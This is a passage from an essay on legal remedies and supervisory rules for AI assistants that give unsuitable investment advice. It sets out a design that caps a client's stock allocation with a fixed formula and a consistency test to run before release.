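A breach of the rules does not automatically give the client a claim for her losses. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under section 206, but they can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return what they paid. A client who had paid $20 a month for three years could recover at most $720, even if she had lost $14,000 of her deposit.

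Regulation Best Interest does not create a private right to sue either. A broker's customer can usually take a dispute to FINRA arbitration, where a violation of the rule may help show negligence. Clients of brokers and advisers may also have claims under state law for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, though their contracts may require arbitration.

She would then have to prove that the advice caused her loss. If the firm shows that she had already bought the fund, or that she asked five assistants and followed the one she liked best, her claim becomes much weaker. Her loss should also be measured against the result of suitable advice, not against a perfect outcome. If a suitable portfolio would have lost $1,000 and hers lost $14,000, the unsuitable advice cost her about $13,000. If stocks had risen instead, she would have no loss to recover.

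British clients have better options. Under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a private person can sue an authorized firm for losses caused by a breach of the suitability rules, but not by a breach of the Consumer Duty. She can also complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and can order compensation. The ombudsman is probably the most practical route for someone whose only evidence is a chat history and a bank statement.

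In *Genil 48 v. Bankinter* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that national law determines the contractual consequences when a firm fails to assess a client properly, as long as the remedy is effective and no worse than the remedy for similar domestic claims. Two clients who received the same unsuitable advice, one in Madrid and one in Vienna, could therefore have quite different claims.

### Human advisers are inconsistent too

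A firm could object that human advisers also react to wording, and that nobody expects an adviser to give identical advice every time. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that models are worse than people. They note that any adviser who relied heavily on one unreliable answer would produce the same swings. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that human advisers also tend to recommend portfolios like their own, so their advice depends partly on something other than the client.

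The objection is right about variation within the defensible range. A regulator that punished an assistant for recommending 5 percent in one conversation and 12 in another would hold it to a stricter standard than it holds people to. It might also encourage firms to be consistent in the easiest way, by giving everybody the same portfolio, and clients who wanted individual advice would be worse off.

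This defense fails for advice outside the suitable range. If a human adviser tells the woman to put 70 percent of the deposit in stocks because she described the odds cheerfully, that advice is also unsuitable, and other advisers making the same mistake would not excuse it.

Assistants also differ from human advisers in two practical ways. One fault in an assistant, like an error in a robo-adviser's code, can affect everyone who words a question in a certain way. And a firm can ask an assistant about the same client again with only the wording changed. It can't run that test cleanly on its staff, because a human adviser would remember the client. Since reasonable care depends partly on what a firm could have checked, it is fair to expect the firm to check its assistant more than its staff.

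The comparison might favor the assistant, because a firm that tests it properly and fixes its faults may get steadier advice from it than from employees. The objection gives regulators a reason to compare the two on the same clients before deciding that human advice is safer.

### What supervision would demand

The SEC's compliance rule, 206(4)-7, requires investment advisers in the United States to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. An adviser can break the rule even if no client has received bad advice. The rule also covers firms that should have registered but haven't, so a technology company that wrongly believed it was outside the Act could be in breach from its first day.

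Sensible policies for an assistant would specify who approves a new model, what tests it must pass and who can switch it off. The annual review is only a minimum, because a supplier may replace its model several times in a year, and test results for the old model are weak evidence of how the new one treats a client's deadline. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, even as they use it more than ever. Examiners may soon notice, since brokers face new reviews under Regulation Best Interest over the coming year, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*.

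FINRA Rule 3110 also requires brokers to have a supervisory system tailored to their business. FINRA considers its rules technologically neutral, so they apply to an AI tool as they would to any other. Its 2026 guidance suggests that firms formally approve a tool before adopting it, test it thoroughly for accuracy and reliability, and keep monitoring prompts and answers, with people checking for errors and bias. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises firms to consider testing before release and again as models or uses change, partly to find situations that produce inconsistent results. A direct way to find them is to ask the same question in several wordings.

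FINRA phrased most of this guidance as practices firms may want to consider. It also found that firms mainly used generative AI to summarize documents and extract information, which is much less risky than advising customers. So the guidance does not specify how much a broker's recommendation may change with wording, or how many clients to test.

FINRA published its next annual report on December 7, 2026. Almazora writes that a quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The new report focuses on agents that can complete tasks with little or no human involvement. FINRA suggests that firms limit agents' access to systems, log their activity in detail, establish clear authority to shut them down, and keep them out of systems for trading, payments or account changes. A firm that followed this advice could let an assistant recommend a portfolio but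 not buy it. A person would have to make the purchase, which would give the woman or an employee a chance to notice that the recommendation didn't fit her deadline.

ESMA's 2024 statement applies more directly to client advice. ESMA holds a firm's management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. It expects firms to check an AI system's inputs beforehand and review its outputs often enough afterwards. Firms should test algorithms and their outcomes for accuracy, fairness and reliability in different market conditions, and match the amount of testing to the risk. Firms must also tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot.

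The statement also covers employees who use outside tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. If an adviser in Paris pastes a client's details into a chat assistant and passes on the answer, that answer counts as the firm's advice. The firm therefore needs some control over this practice, even if it has never bought an AI product.

ESMA's later work on AI has mostly dealt with other matters. Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 3* (2026) describes a February 2026 article on how widely firms in EU securities markets use AI. Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 8 2026* (2026) describes a July joint statement by ESMA and the EU's banking and insurance authorities on cyber risk and the most capable models. In March 2026, ESMA received questions about who has "advised" a client when one employee talks to her and a partly automated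 system assesses suitability, but its published list of questions shows no answer. The 2024 statement and the suitability guidelines therefore remain the main EU guidance on this subject.

The UK relies on its general rules, so a firm must meet the same suitability test whichever tool it uses. Under the Consumer Duty, it must also monitor the results its customers get. Senior managers can be personally accountable for the parts of the business they run, so a firm should be able to name the person responsible for its assistant.

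### An interview followed by fixed limits

A firm can meet most of these demands by having the language model interview the client and leaving the limit on risk to ordinary software. The model would ask what the money is for, when the client needs it, the smallest sum she could manage with, whether she could wait and what else she owns. It should also ask how large a loss she would accept over a given period, which ESMA prefers to asking whether she feels comfortable with risk.

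The model would then record on a short form that she needs at least $60,000 in the spring of 2029, can't wait and has no other savings. It would read the form back to her, and she would confirm or correct each item. Without a confirmed date and sum, the software would not produce a recommendation.

Next, the software would calculate the largest share she could hold in stocks:

c = (W - P) / (d W)

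Here W is her savings today, P is what she would have to put in the safe asset now to be sure of the sum she needs, and d is the fall in stocks that the firm wants her to be able to survive. If stocks fall by d immediately and never recover, she loses W - P and still has P, which grows to the required sum by her deadline.

For the woman, W is $60,000 and P is about $56,500 at a safe rate of 2 percent. If d is 50 percent, the limit is 3,500 / 30,000, or about 12 percent. American stocks fell by slightly more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, so this value of d is severe but not absurd. The table gives the limit for other deadlines.

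| Years until she needs the money | Limit if she needs all of today's savings | Limit if she could manage with 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 24% |
| 3 | 12% | 30% |
| 5 | 19% | 37% |
| 10 | 36% | 53% |
| 20 | 66% | 79% |
| 30 | 90% | 100% |

The firm would recommend the lower of this limit and the share that her attitude to risk supports. If her answer of 8 out of 10 supports 70 percent in stocks and a later answer of 6 supports 53 percent, she gets 12 percent, the limit, both times. Her risk answer would still matter if it supported less than 12 percent, and much more for someone with no fixed sum to protect. The model would explain the recommendation, and the software would block any text that gave a different percentage or named a fund outside the approved list. That list would exclude products that can't pay out by her deadline.

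This design moves the risk of frame sensitivity from the recommendation to the interview. The model might record "when my lease ends" as the wrong year, or treat the sum a client hopes for as the smallest sum she can accept. Reading the form back to the client should catch many of these errors, but some clients will confirm it without checking. The firm therefore has to test the whole conversation, not only the formula.

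A release test could use 3,000 invented clients who need a fixed sum within five years and have no other savings. Each would talk to the assistant twice, with the same facts in different words. The firm would vary the order of the facts and describe the odds as gains or losses, and some of the clients would sound frightened or enthusiastic. It would release the assistant only if it met four conditions:

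- No client receives a recommendation above the limit calculated from her true facts, in either wording.
- The average difference in stock share between the two wordings is at most 1 percentage point more than the difference between identical conversations, measured on 300 clients.
- In 300 further conversations where the client leaves out her deadline, the assistant always obtains it before recommending anything.
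- In another 300, where the client confirms a real change in her deadline or the sum she needs, the recommended share moves by at least 80 percent of the correct amount.

An assistant could pass the other conditions by recommending no stocks to anyone, but it would fail the last one. Bakshi and colleagues used a similar threshold in their clarification test, where models had to keep at least 0.8 of their normal response to a change the client confirmed.

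The number of clients determines how much a clean result shows. If none of n independent cases fails, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 clients. Two wordings for the same client are not independent, so the firm can't count them as 6,000 cases. The result also applies only to clients like the invented ones. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, 10 of every 10,000 such clients would still get advice above their limit, so the firm would need to keep checking real conversations. ESMA already expects firms to be able to suspend automated advice if they find an error likely to make it unsuitable.

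The whole test takes about 7,000 conversations. Bakshi and colleagues paid about a fifth of a cent per request in their clarification test. At that price, the whole test would cost about $75 if each conversation had five requests, and more if the conversations were longer. The firm could afford to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the list of funds.

No regulator has approved these thresholds, and another firm might reasonably choose different ones. The limit would also be too strict for some clients, such as someone who doesn't mention that their family would help them. An employee could review those cases and record the reason for any exception. A supervisor who thought a 50 percent fall too mild could ask the firm to assume 60 percent, which would lower the woman's limit from 12 to about 10 percent, however she worded her question.
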